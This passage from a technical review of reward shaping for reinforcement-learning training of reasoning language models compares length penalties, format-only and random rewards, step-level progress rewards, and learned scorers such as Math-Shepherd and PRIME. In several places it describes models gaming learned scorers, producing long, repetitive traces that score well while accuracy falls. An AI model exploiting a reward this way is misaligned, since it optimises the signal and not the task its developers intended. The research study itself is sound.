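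Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, do the opposite and reward length in wrong answers, on the theory that a model should explore more when it is failing. If s is a length score from 0 to 1 and p is the share of the group that is correct, their reward is

- 1 − α × s × p for a correct answer
- α × s × (1 − p) for a wrong answer

When α = 0.4 and a quarter of the traces in a group are correct, the longest correct trace gets a reward of 0.9, the longest wrong one 0.3 and the shortest wrong one 0. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 39.6% on AIME 2024 when trained with this reward and 29.1% when trained with ordinary GRPO. On problems that both versions solved, traces averaged 1,327 tokens with this reward and 1,804 with ordinary GRPO.

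The benefit of penalizing long correct answers and rewarding long wrong ones varied. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, slightly below the 68.9% for ordinary GRPO. Removing the reward for long wrong answers while keeping the penalty on long correct ones lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 49.8% to 48.3%. It also lowered the model's pass@64 (the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct) on AMC from 77.0% to 72.5%. These results suggest that penalizing length alone narrows the range of problems a model can solve over many attempts, though they come from one small model.

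### A neat wrong trace against a messy correct one

Suppose a group contains a neat trace and a messy one. The neat trace gives a wrong answer in 2,000 tokens, all in the right language and with every tag in place. The messy trace gives the right answer in 6,000 tokens, with no tags and only 60% of its words in the right language, but the verifier can still find the answer. The table shows the rewards each trace would receive, assuming DeepSeek's accuracy and format rewards are each 0 or 1.

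| Reward | Neat and wrong | Messy and correct | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| R1-Zero's accuracy and format rewards | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| The same plus the language reward | 2 | 1.6 | Wrong |
| Correctness and length in *DAPO* | −1 | 1 | Correct |
| ShorterBetter (α = 2), if another correct trace has 2,000 tokens | 0 | −2 | Wrong |
| ShorterBetter (α = 2), if the messy trace is the only correct one | −4 | 2 | Correct |

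With equal weights for accuracy and format, a correct but badly formatted trace ties with a wrong but well-formatted one, so GRPO would reinforce both equally. If the verifier needs the tags to find the answer, the correct trace earns 0 and the wrong one scores higher. In ShorterBetter, which trace scores higher depends on the rest of the group. With α = 2, a correct trace more than 2,000 tokens over the target length scores lower than a wrong trace at the target length.

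Every correct trace outscores every wrong one only if the largest possible difference in form rewards is smaller than the reward for correctness. Lin and colleagues require α to be below 1/2, so correct traces always receive at least 1/2 and wrong ones at most 1/2. This is stricter than GRPO needs, because rollouts in a group share the same p, so any α below 1 would rank the correct ones first.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts α × L / L_max, where L_max is the maximum length, and recommends a small α so that the penalty does not disturb the main reward. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* warns that subtracting a large penalty from 1 can bring the reward for a long correct answer close to 0, so it adds the length term to 1 instead.

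Even when a reward ranks individual traces correctly, the most accurate policy may not receive the highest average reward. In the earlier example of a bonus for self-checking, giving the bonus only for correct answers lowers the less accurate policy's average reward from 0.95 to 0.935, which is still higher than the more accurate policy's 0.90. A length penalty can cause a lasting conflict between accuracy and reward, since some questions need long traces.

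### Training on form alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, removed correctness from the reward entirely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba with extensive mathematical training. One version earned 1 for a correctly formatted mathematical answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer was right. Another also earned a length reward. If x is the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, the length reward is

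- 1 − (1 − x / 0.5)² for x up to 0.5
- 1 − 2 × ((x − 0.5) / 0.5)² for x above 0.5

Responses could be at most 3,072 tokens long. A response of 1,536 tokens earned 1, one of 768 tokens earned 0.75, and one that reached the limit earned −1. A badly formatted response could earn at most 0 in total. The drop past the halfway point matters because when the researchers added a bonus that kept growing with length to a correctness reward, by step 54 of training 52.9% of responses were being cut off at the limit and accuracy fell sharply.

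The model's average score on three sets of contest and textbook problems started at 36.6%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 53.0%, rewarding format alone raised it to 51.6%, and rewarding format and length raised it to 56.8%. The three rewards ranked in the same order with a second training set. The advantage of format and length over correctness is small enough that it could partly be chance, since it includes a difference of two problems on AIME 2024. The result for format alone is more surprising, because that reward contained no information about which answers were right.

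Much of the early training seems to have taught the model to present answers it could already find. More than 85% of the total improvement came in the first 15 steps, and the format-only model then stopped improving. On MATH-500, the format reward raised the share of well-formatted answers from 87.3% to 96.3%, and the share of correct answers rose by a similar amount, from 61.7% to 70.1%. Some of the new correct answers may have been ones that the checking program could not read before. The untrained model's pass@64 on MATH-500 was already 94.0%, and no kind of training raised it above 94.4%. On AIME 2024, the correctness reward raised pass@64 from 63.3% to 73.3%, while both form-based rewards reached only 66.7%. The correctness reward may therefore have taught the model something about the hardest problems that the form-based rewards did not. Xin and colleagues expect their method to do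 little for a weaker base model.

### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release.

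This weakens the case for form rewards as substitutes for correctness. Xin and colleagues used the same base model, and their format reward raised its MATH-500 score by 21.8 points, almost exactly the gain from random rewards. The two studies used different set-ups, so the match may be a coincidence. But Xin and colleagues did not test a random reward, so their results cannot separate the effect of rewarding format from that of training this model on almost anything.

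Random rewards should not teach a model anything on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) models them as a fair coin flip for each rollout, which gives every trace an average advantage of zero and leaves the basic policy gradient with no preferred direction. Shao and colleagues looked to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, as a possible source of direction. With the common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability and so has no effect. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and could strengthen patterns the model already tends to produce, such as Qwen's code-like reasoning, which tends to help it with mathematics.

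Chen and colleagues calculate that this bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They find that clipping instead lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, which makes the model more certain of its usual choices. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same drop with random rewards in Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Lower entropy can't be the whole explanation, since other studies found no comparable gains in Llama or OLMo. Chen and colleagues also conclude that lower entropy does not improve accuracy by itself. But they saw gains from random rewards in some Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, and stronger models tended to gain more.

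Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official chat template sharply lowers the base model's score, so much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score it gets without the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and other meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Memorization fits the weak results on AIME 2025, but it does not easily explain the gains that Chen and colleagues found in other models.

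*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a broader explanation, based on what the starting model can already do with the information in its prompt. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Under this explanation, the instruction can draw out useful behavior, but only if the model has already learned it, and some random updates happen to make that behavior easier to use.

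## Rewards for progress at each step

A progress reward, unlike rewards for format and length, depends on whether each step of a trace helps to solve the problem. It is the model's chance of reaching the correct answer after a step, minus its chance before that step. Nobody has to label the steps, because a developer can estimate both chances by having the model finish the trace several times from each point and counting the answers that pass the verifier. These estimates can locate the mistake in a failed attempt, but they require generating a lot of extra text. When Singh and colleagues compared methods using the same amount of computation in November 2026, rewarding only the final answer worked better.

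### Estimating the value of a partial trace

The value of a partial trace is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. To estimate it, the training program cuts a rollout at some point, feeds the text up to the cut back into the model, and samples several continuations. The fraction that pass the verifier is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value, meaning one that uses random samples instead of an exact calculation. The reward for a step is then

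reward = (value after the step) − (value before the step)

Suppose two of eight rollouts solve the cookie problem, so the value of the question alone is about 0.25. In the failed attempt that ends with "96 ÷ 16 = 8", the program samples four continuations after each of the first two steps. It needs none after the last step, because the verifier has already rejected the answer.

| Trace up to | Correct continuations | Value | Step reward | GRPO advantage | Sum |
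|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | – | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| 8 dozen | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.50 | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| 96 cookies | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| 96 ÷ 16 = 8 | – | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

GRPO alone penalizes all three steps equally. Adding the step rewards, as Singh and colleagues do, puts most of the penalty on the wrong division. Step rewards can also provide a signal when all eight rollouts fail, as long as some continuation succeeds.

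Four continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 60% after "8 dozen" and 90% after "96 cookies", the second step should receive +0.30 credit. But with four continuations at each cut, it receives zero credit about 20% of the time and negative credit about 6% of the time. Zhang's survey mentions that feeding the text back in also adds noise, because it does not restore the exact internal state the model had when it wrote the text.

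The noise averages out over many rollouts. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note in *VinePPO* that the average update is correct with any number of continuations, even one, as long as the current model writes them. This holds even though the invariance theorem does not cover step rewards used this way.

### Training a scorer on the estimates

A developer can sample the continuations once, before reinforcement learning begins, and train a second model to predict the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Math-Shepherd* to avoid paying people to label steps. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight continuations from each step. A step's "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They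 trained the second model on hard labels, mainly because these fit easily into ordinary language-model training.

During PPO training, the scorer then gave a reward after every step. The table gives the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after different kinds of training.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 77.9% | 28.6% |
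| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with a scorer for whole solutions | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with the step scorer | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The results came out in the same order for a second 7-billion-parameter model, LLaMA2-7B. However, both PPO runs used learned scorers, so the comparison does not show how step scores would do against a verifier that checks the actual answer. The accuracy figures also leave out the computation needed for labeling. *Math-Shepherd* labeled about 440,000 solutions. With five steps per solution and eight continuations per step, that would take 17.6 million continuations. The developer has to generate them only once, but the labels reflect the strengths of the model that wrote the continuations, which may differ from those of the model in training.

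In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time and applied it to logic questions. They trained a scorer partly to smooth out the noise in the estimates, and counted a step as promising only if a minimum number of its continuations had succeeded. They then trained a model on pairs of solutions, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. With pairs based only on final answers, the model scored 53.1% on the LogiQA-v2 test. Adding pairs in which both solutions were correct but the scorer preferred one raised this to 55.5%.

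Math-Shepherd's scores measure the value after each step rather than the change in value. If a trace's reward is the sum of these scores, each extra step with a positive score raises it, even if the step repeats an earlier one. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw this kind of failure when they used a scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data without a verifier. The reward rose quickly, but the outputs became long and repetitive and accuracy fell.

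Their alternative, conditional reward modeling, gives each step a reward of log(1 − h), where h is the probability that the step puts the correct answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has. In the failed cookie trace, a scorer might estimate h at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 for the three steps. The rewards would be −0.05, −0.05 and −2.30, which add up to about −2.41. This is the logarithm of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.09, the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. No step can earn a positive reward, so repeating steps cannot raise the total.

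Zhang and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without a verifier:

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step scorer, no verifier | 71.6% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 36.9% |
| Conditional scorer, no verifier | 77.8% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| Verifier only | 76.2% | 30.0% | 16.6% | 43.7% |
| Conditional scorer and verifier | 80.4% | 33.3% | 26.6% | 49.7% |

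The conditional scorer clearly outperformed the ordinary one. Its lead over the verifier is less certain, because several of the tests are small. On AIME 2024, adding the verifier lowered the score from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from the theory of potential-based shaping, using the logarithm of the estimated chance of success as the potential. But this potential is not zero at the end of a trace, so the theory's guarantee does not apply. Without a verifier, the model's entire reward is the scorer's estimate of whether the solution is right. The method's safety therefore depends on the scorer being hard to fool, and the experiments support that only for the length of training they covered.

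### Estimating values during training

VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions in PPO with Monte Carlo estimates of value and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It samples new continuations throughout training to compute these estimates, so they always reflect the current model. Every token in a step receives the same advantage, which is the change in estimated value across that step. The algorithm does not train on the continuations.

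Kazemnejad and colleagues wanted to explain why GRPO performs well even though it gives every token in a rollout the same credit, since reinforcement-learning theory suggests that finer credit should help. They found that PPO's critic was often wrong about the value of a partial trace and barely beat random guessing when it compared alternative next steps, so GRPO may have lost little by dropping the critic. They also estimated how individual steps affected the chance of success on a set of competition problems, and found that most had hardly any effect.

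The VinePPO paper tested models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, with 64 training rollouts per question for every method. VinePPO took longer per update than PPO but reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the total time. At the same accuracy on the training problems, it also scored higher than other methods on new problems. This could matter when a developer has plenty of computing power but few hard questions with checkable answers.

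*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) estimates value with much less computation. The training program cuts the reasoning trace at the points where the model was most uncertain about its next token. At each cut, it forces the model to answer within about 16 tokens instead of finishing its reasoning, and estimates the value as the fraction of these forced answers that are correct. This value differs from VinePPO's because a model could be halfway through a sound calculation and certain to finish it correctly, but still be unable to state the answer in 16 tokens.

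SHAPE also discourages long segments. The advantage for a segment is

A = R + 0.3 × (γ × value after − value before)

R is the outcome reward, and γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. If a segment raises the value from 0.50 to 0.75, the term in parentheses is 0.25 for a very short segment and 0.175 for a long one. If the value rises from 0 to 0.25, the term is 0.25 for a very short segment and 0.225 for a long one. Length therefore reduces the term more when the model is already likely to succeed. The table compares average results on five sets of mathematics problems.

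| Starting model | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with SHAPE | Tokens with GRPO | Tokens with SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | 6,111 | 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | 9,650 | 7,404 |

The gains are fairly consistent, but the table does not isolate the effect of the step values, because SHAPE also gives more credit to tokens where the model was uncertain. The token counts measure the length of the trained model's answers, not the compute used in training.

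An earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), gives each segment a bonus of R minus the value at the segment's start. That value does not depend on what the model writes next, so subtracting it only changes the baseline. On average, the bonus therefore gives the model no incentive to get into difficulty deliberately and then recover, although Ai and colleagues argue that a model could earn larger bonuses this way. The tokens that caused the difficulty also receive no credit for the later bonus. MRT's weakness is more that its bonus adds little to the outcome reward except a better baseline, and its average accuracy was close to GRPO's on two of the three models.

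### Progress and correctness

A progress reward measures how useful a step is to a particular model, so a false step can earn a positive reward. Suppose the model writes "4 × 2 = 6 dozen" in the cookie problem. The multiplication is wrong, but the method is right and the model usually corrects the error later. If the step raises the model's chance of success from 25% to 75%, it earns +0.50.

Suppose the model writes "16 people make 8 pairs", which is true, but then divides the cookies by 8 instead of 16. If its chance of success falls from 25% to zero when it writes that statement, the step earns a reward of −0.25 even though the statement is true.

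| Step | True? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress reward | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 2 = 6 dozen", usually corrected | No | 75% | +0.50 | Low |
| "16 people make 8 pairs", usually misused | Yes | 0% | −0.25 | High |

Progress rewards that credit a wrong step are acceptable if the developer only wants more correct answers from this model, but not if the developer wants traces that a reader can trust line by line. Hard labels, which mark a step as good if at least one sampled continuation succeeds, make the problem worse. With eight continuations, an error that the model recovers from only 10% of the time will still be marked as good 57% of the time.

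The reward for the true step about pairs also depends on which model writes the continuations. A more careful model might ignore the step and solve the problem anyway, in which case the step would earn about zero. Zhang's survey makes the general point that different continuation models define different quantities, and that predicting success is not the same as measuring a step's causal contribution to it.

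*Rewarding Progress* (2024) turns this dependence into a design choice. It recommends measuring progress under a "prover", a model other than the one in training. In its notation, the combined reward for a step is

Q^π + α × A^μ

Q^π is the current model's chance of success after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and α is the weight on A^μ. The A^μ term can reward a useful step that the current model cannot yet build on. Suppose the current model fails after every first step, but the prover succeeds 20% of the time from the question and 60% of the time after "8 dozen". Q^π is then 0 for every first step, but A^μ is +0.40 for "8 dozen".

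The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong for the questions. If it always fails or always succeeds, its value stays at zero or one throughout, so no step earns a reward. In a simplified example, *Rewarding Progress* found that the combined reward made the chance of at least one success in N attempts grow five times as fast with N as training on Q^π alone. The example assumed exact values, so the figure does not include the computation needed to estimate them.

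### Checking steps without continuations

The proof checker Lean reports errors in individual tactics, the commands that make up a proof. Kim and Yun get their step rewards from these reports with almost no extra computation, because the training program already has to run Lean to check the whole proof. They penalize the first tactic with an error and every tactic after it, since the later tactics depend on a broken proof.

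Lean accepts a valid tactic even if it makes no progress toward completing the proof, so it would not flag a step like "16 people make 8 pairs". Kim and Yun compensate by keeping the outcome reward. They also subtract the group's success rate from each step reward and add the result to the first token of the tactic, which usually determines what kind of step follows.

In a group where two of eight proofs succeed, each tactic in a successful proof gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. In a failed proof, a sound tactic before the first error gets −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.35. Most of the difference still depends on whether the whole proof succeeded. If all eight proofs fail, sound tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.10, so there is still a signal separating sound steps from faulty ones, while GRPO alone would provide none.

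Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover, and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts. On MiniF2F, a test set of mathematics problems, the share was 56.7% before training, 57.9% after training with outcome rewards alone and 59.2% with both kinds of reward. On ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, it was about 19% in all three cases. With only 32 attempts, training with both kinds of reward did better on both tests.

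Further experiments make it less clear how much the step checks themselves contributed. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, whether or not it contained an error, the MiniF2F score was 58.7% with 64 attempts and 57.7% with 32, the latter slightly above the 57.1% for their main method. ProofNet scores fell by about one percentage point. Extra weight on the first token of each tactic may therefore explain part of the gain.

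Ordinary mathematical writing has no equivalent of Lean, but correct solutions to a problem often pass through the same intermediate results. For *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions from several strong models and had one model extract the conclusions those solutions shared, to use as checkpoints. Their training set has 3,870 problems, with an average of 7.6 checkpoints each. A simple program looks for the checkpoints in each new rollout. One version of the reward gives half its weight to the final answer and half to the share of checkpoints found.

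For the cookie problem, the checkpoints might be "8 dozen" and "96 cookies". A rollout that reached both and then divided wrongly would get 0.5 instead of 0. The method needs no continuations during training, but it needs solutions from capable models in advance. Checkpoints are also an imperfect guide to correctness. Yan and colleagues found that a correct solution contained a larger share of the problem's checkpoints than a wrong one between 63% and 77% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

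### The matched-compute study

Most comparisons give each method the same number of updates or training rollouts. Singh and colleagues instead gave each method the same number of generated tokens, counting those in continuations, and also compared methods after equal training time. They ran 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down their main hypotheses and comparisons before each study. They tested step rewards only on the four Qwen models, and used the two Llama models in separate experiments on choosing training questions.

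The Monte Carlo reward was computed by cutting each rollout at five fixed positions into six segments and sampling four continuations from each cut. The change in value across each segment was then added to the GRPO advantage. If the segments are equally long and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, one continuation from every cut adds up to 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 rollouts. Four from every cut add up to 10 rollouts for each original rollout, so continuations make up 10/11, or 91%, of all the text, which matches the share Singh and colleagues measured.

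The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems with a budget of 12.25 million tokens. Training with the Monte Carlo reward used up this budget after 50 updates, while outcome-only GRPO completed 584. The Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead after equal numbers of updates, but 14.3 points behind after equal numbers of tokens. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. This gap was smaller because a computer can generate many continuations at once and does not have to train on them.

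Fewer continuations reduced the loss. The table gives results from twelve further runs of each method with new random seeds. The last three columns show the difference in accuracy from outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Accuracy at the token limit | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome-only GRPO) | 0% | 599 | 41.2% | – | – | – |
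| 1 | 70% | 163 | 34.3% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | 29.9% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | 26.3% | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

Using more continuations brought little benefit per update. Singh and colleagues calculated that, with four continuations per cut, random variation among the continuations contributed only about 4% of the update's mean squared size. Better value estimates could therefore improve learning only slightly. The remaining noise comes from sources such as the small number of rollouts in each update.

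At equal tokens, the reward with four continuations trailed outcome-only GRPO by 8.0 to 10.0 points on all three Qwen3 models and by 9.8 points on GSM8K, although these comparisons had only three runs per method. The main experiment may have exaggerated the deficit because it limited each rollout to 380 tokens. This limit cut off 73% of the untrained model's attempts, so much of the early learning was learning to finish in time. Outcome-only GRPO had more opportunity to learn this because it made many more updates. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit was 6.6 points.

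A comparison at equal tokens might also be unfair to the Monte Carlo reward, since generating continuations takes less time than training on the same amount of text. Singh and colleagues therefore let several methods run for as long as outcome-only GRPO needed to use up its token budget, again with a limit of 768 tokens:

| Method | Difference from outcome-only GRPO at equal time |
|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 points |
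| One continuation per cut | −1.1 points, possibly due to chance |
| A version of VinePPO | −1.1 points |
| Training on the continuations as well | −5.2 points |

None of them beat outcome-only GRPO, but the gap had become small for the version that used the least compute, with one continuation per cut. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 points ahead.

Singh and colleagues also tried replacing the continuations with a simple critic that predicted the value of each partial trace from the model's internal activations. At equal tokens, rewarding changes in the predicted value lowered accuracy by 0.4 points compared with outcome-only GRPO, a difference that could be chance. Using the prediction as a baseline instead raised it by 0.7 points. But fitting the critic took extra time, and at equal training time the two versions were 1.2 and 0.7 points behind outcome-only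 GRPO, respectively.

The researchers had more success using a similar predictor to choose training questions that the model had about an even chance of solving. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B for the same number of tokens, but produced no clear gain on the other four models with the same range of questions. Raising the initial learning rate for outcome-only GRPO helped nearly as much, so the comparison also depends on how carefully the developer tuned the baseline.

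### Why the gradient test was misleading

A developer can check whether a new reward pushes the model in a useful direction before starting a full training run. Singh and colleagues calculated the update from a fixed batch of rollouts and compared its direction with a separate estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. They looked only at the part of the update that came from rewarding steps within a rollout differently, since outcome rewards can already raise or lower the weight of whole rollouts. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they shuffled the step rewards within each rollout, the similarity was about zero.

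The reward therefore contained information about which steps helped, but a good direction did not guarantee that training would go well. In a separate experiment with a higher learning rate, adding the step reward with a small weight made no clear difference to accuracy. With a large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, although the similarity stayed above 0.96. The model's outputs also became more random and moved much further from those of the original model, which suggests that training relied too heavily on a signal that was accurate only for small changes.

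A second test also accounted for noise and compute. With four continuations, the reward's estimated efficiency was 1.56 times that of outcome-only GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times per generated token. The per-token figure was 0.27 with two continuations and 0.45 with one. The test correctly predicted the order of the three rewards in training.

The test was less reliable at predicting the size of the effects. Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward with an efficiency of 0.45 would need 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as many tokens as outcome-only GRPO to reach the same accuracy. With one continuation per cut, this predicted a final accuracy of 35.9%, but the actual accuracy was 34.3%. Across the three Monte Carlo rewards and the two versions of the critic, the predictions were too high by an average of 0.8 to 1.8 points, an error that could easily hide whether a reward is useful.

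### Earlier efficiency claims and longer traces

The matched-compute study does not directly refute the claim that VinePPO cuts training time by up to a factor of three. That figure compares VinePPO with PPO, which has to train a critic, while Singh and colleagues compare step rewards with GRPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported higher accuracy for VinePPO than for GRPO, but they gave both methods the same number of training rollouts and did not count VinePPO's continuations, of which there were nine at every reasoning step. Their models had also learned beforehand from worked solutions to the training problems. Singh and colleagues adapted the method to their own set-up rather than reproducing the original experiment.

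The results weaken the general argument that finer credit must make training more efficient. Step rewards improved each update, but outcome-only GRPO could make several times as many updates with the same compute. The fivefold gain in *Rewarding Progress* does not show whether step rewards are more efficient overall, because the simplified example provided the values without having to estimate them. Math-Shepherd's gains in accuracy similarly leave out the compute needed to collect its labels.

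Small models and short traces may be an unfavorable test for step rewards. GRPO penalizes far more correct steps in a long failed trace than in a short one, so better credit assignment could help more on long traces. Larger models might also recover from errors more often, which would change the rewards' values and how useful they are. Singh and colleagues leave these questions open.

Longer rollouts also require more text for continuations. According to Zhang's survey, DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025. If a rollout of that length were cut in five places, with four continuations from each cut, the continuations would still make up about 91% of the tokens generated, but each segment would be nearly 4,000 tokens long and could contain many good and bad steps. Keeping the segments at about 63 tokens, as in the main experiment, would take some 364 cuts. Four continuations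 from each would require about 728 times as much text as the rollout itself, or nearly 17 million tokens, which is more than the entire training budget of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Long traces therefore need a way to estimate progress that takes less compute. SHAPE's forced answers are one candidate, since eight 16-token answers at each of ten cuts would add only 1,280 tokens to a trace, although the model would also have to process the text before each cut. Another is to train a scorer in advance, as Math-Shepherd does, because the developer can reuse it across many training runs. Singh and colleagues did not test either method at equal compute.

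## Rewards from learned scorers and model judges

A second model can score the trace, so the developer doesn't have to generate continuations. This scorer may be a network that outputs a number or a language model that grades the trace. It can judge things that a final answer doesn't reveal, such as whether a proof has a gap. But its scores are predictions, and a policy that trains on them for long enough tends to produce traces that score well without being good.

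### Token rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to score every token using only labels for final answers. Their method needs two copies of a language model. The reference copy, π_ref, stays fixed, while the scorer, π_φ, trains on complete solutions labeled correct or wrong. The score of a complete trace y is

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

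Training raises this score for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, so the scorer learns to give correct solutions more probability than the reference copy does. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm therefore splits into a sum with one term per token, and each term serves as that token's reward:

r(yₜ) = β log [π_φ(yₜ | text so far) / π_ref(yₜ | text so far)]

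Suppose β is 0.05 and, in the failed cookie trace, the scorer's probability is 1.5 times the reference copy's for "8 dozen", 1.2 times for "96 cookies", and only 0.1 times for the wrong division. The three steps then earn about +0.020, +0.009 and −0.115, so the wrong division is penalized without anyone having to label it as the mistake.

It isn't obvious that these terms should measure progress, since a total can be split among tokens in many ways. The justification comes from averaging over all the ways the reference copy might finish a partial trace. In the average of π_φ(y) / π_ref(y), the reference copy's probabilities for the continuations cancel. What remains is the ratio for the partial trace, multiplied by the sum of the scorer's probabilities for all continuations, which is 1. Therefore

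β log [π_φ(partial trace) / π_ref(partial trace)] = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

The left side is the running total of the token rewards. The right side is an average of the final score that gives extra weight to high-scoring continuations, much like a Monte Carlo value but computed without sampling. The weighting places it between the plain average and the maximum. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes it more accurate than either, because the average underrates steps that a weak model cannot continue successfully, and the maximum overrates steps that rarely lead to a high score.

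The equation holds for any two language models, even if the scorer learned from random labels. It guarantees that the token rewards agree with the scorer's score for a complete trace, but not that the score is right. In experiments, the scorer was better at choosing the best of several solutions to competition problems than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Collecting Math-Shepherd's step labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training a scorer on outcomes, and adding those labels to the scorer's training did not improve it further.

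*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME. The policy, the scorer and the reference copy all start as the same model. For each update, the policy generates four solutions to each of 256 questions, and the verifier checks the answers. The scorer trains on the results and supplies the token rewards. Each token's advantage combines the outcome reward with the token rewards from that token onward, after subtracting a baseline from each reward.

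The experiment started with a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming tests. After 240 updates, the average was 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. Training with outcome rewards alone also took 2.5 times as many updates to reach the same training reward. Comparing by updates is fairer here than for Monte Carlo rewards, because PRIME generates no extra text. Each PRIME update still takes longer, because PRIME runs and trains the scorer as well as the policy.

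### Ranking correct traces

PRIME's scorer learns from the verifier's labels, so it has no direct way to learn that one correct trace is better reasoned than another. The thinking reward model in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* learns only from such comparisons. It uses four criteria, which the paper calls the ME² principle:

| | Efficiency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
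| Macro (the whole trace) | Opens new branches and rechecks work only when needed | Stays on the problem and moves logically from part to part |
| Micro (single steps) | Avoids repetition and needless wording | Makes valid, justified and consistent statements |

To compare two traces, a program splits each into steps, and a language model decides which earlier steps each one builds on. The resulting graph shows where the reasoning branches and merges. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judges the macro criteria from a summary of the graph and the micro criteria from the steps on the main path to the answer. The researchers kept only the preferences that stayed the same when they repeated the comparison and swapped the order of the traces.

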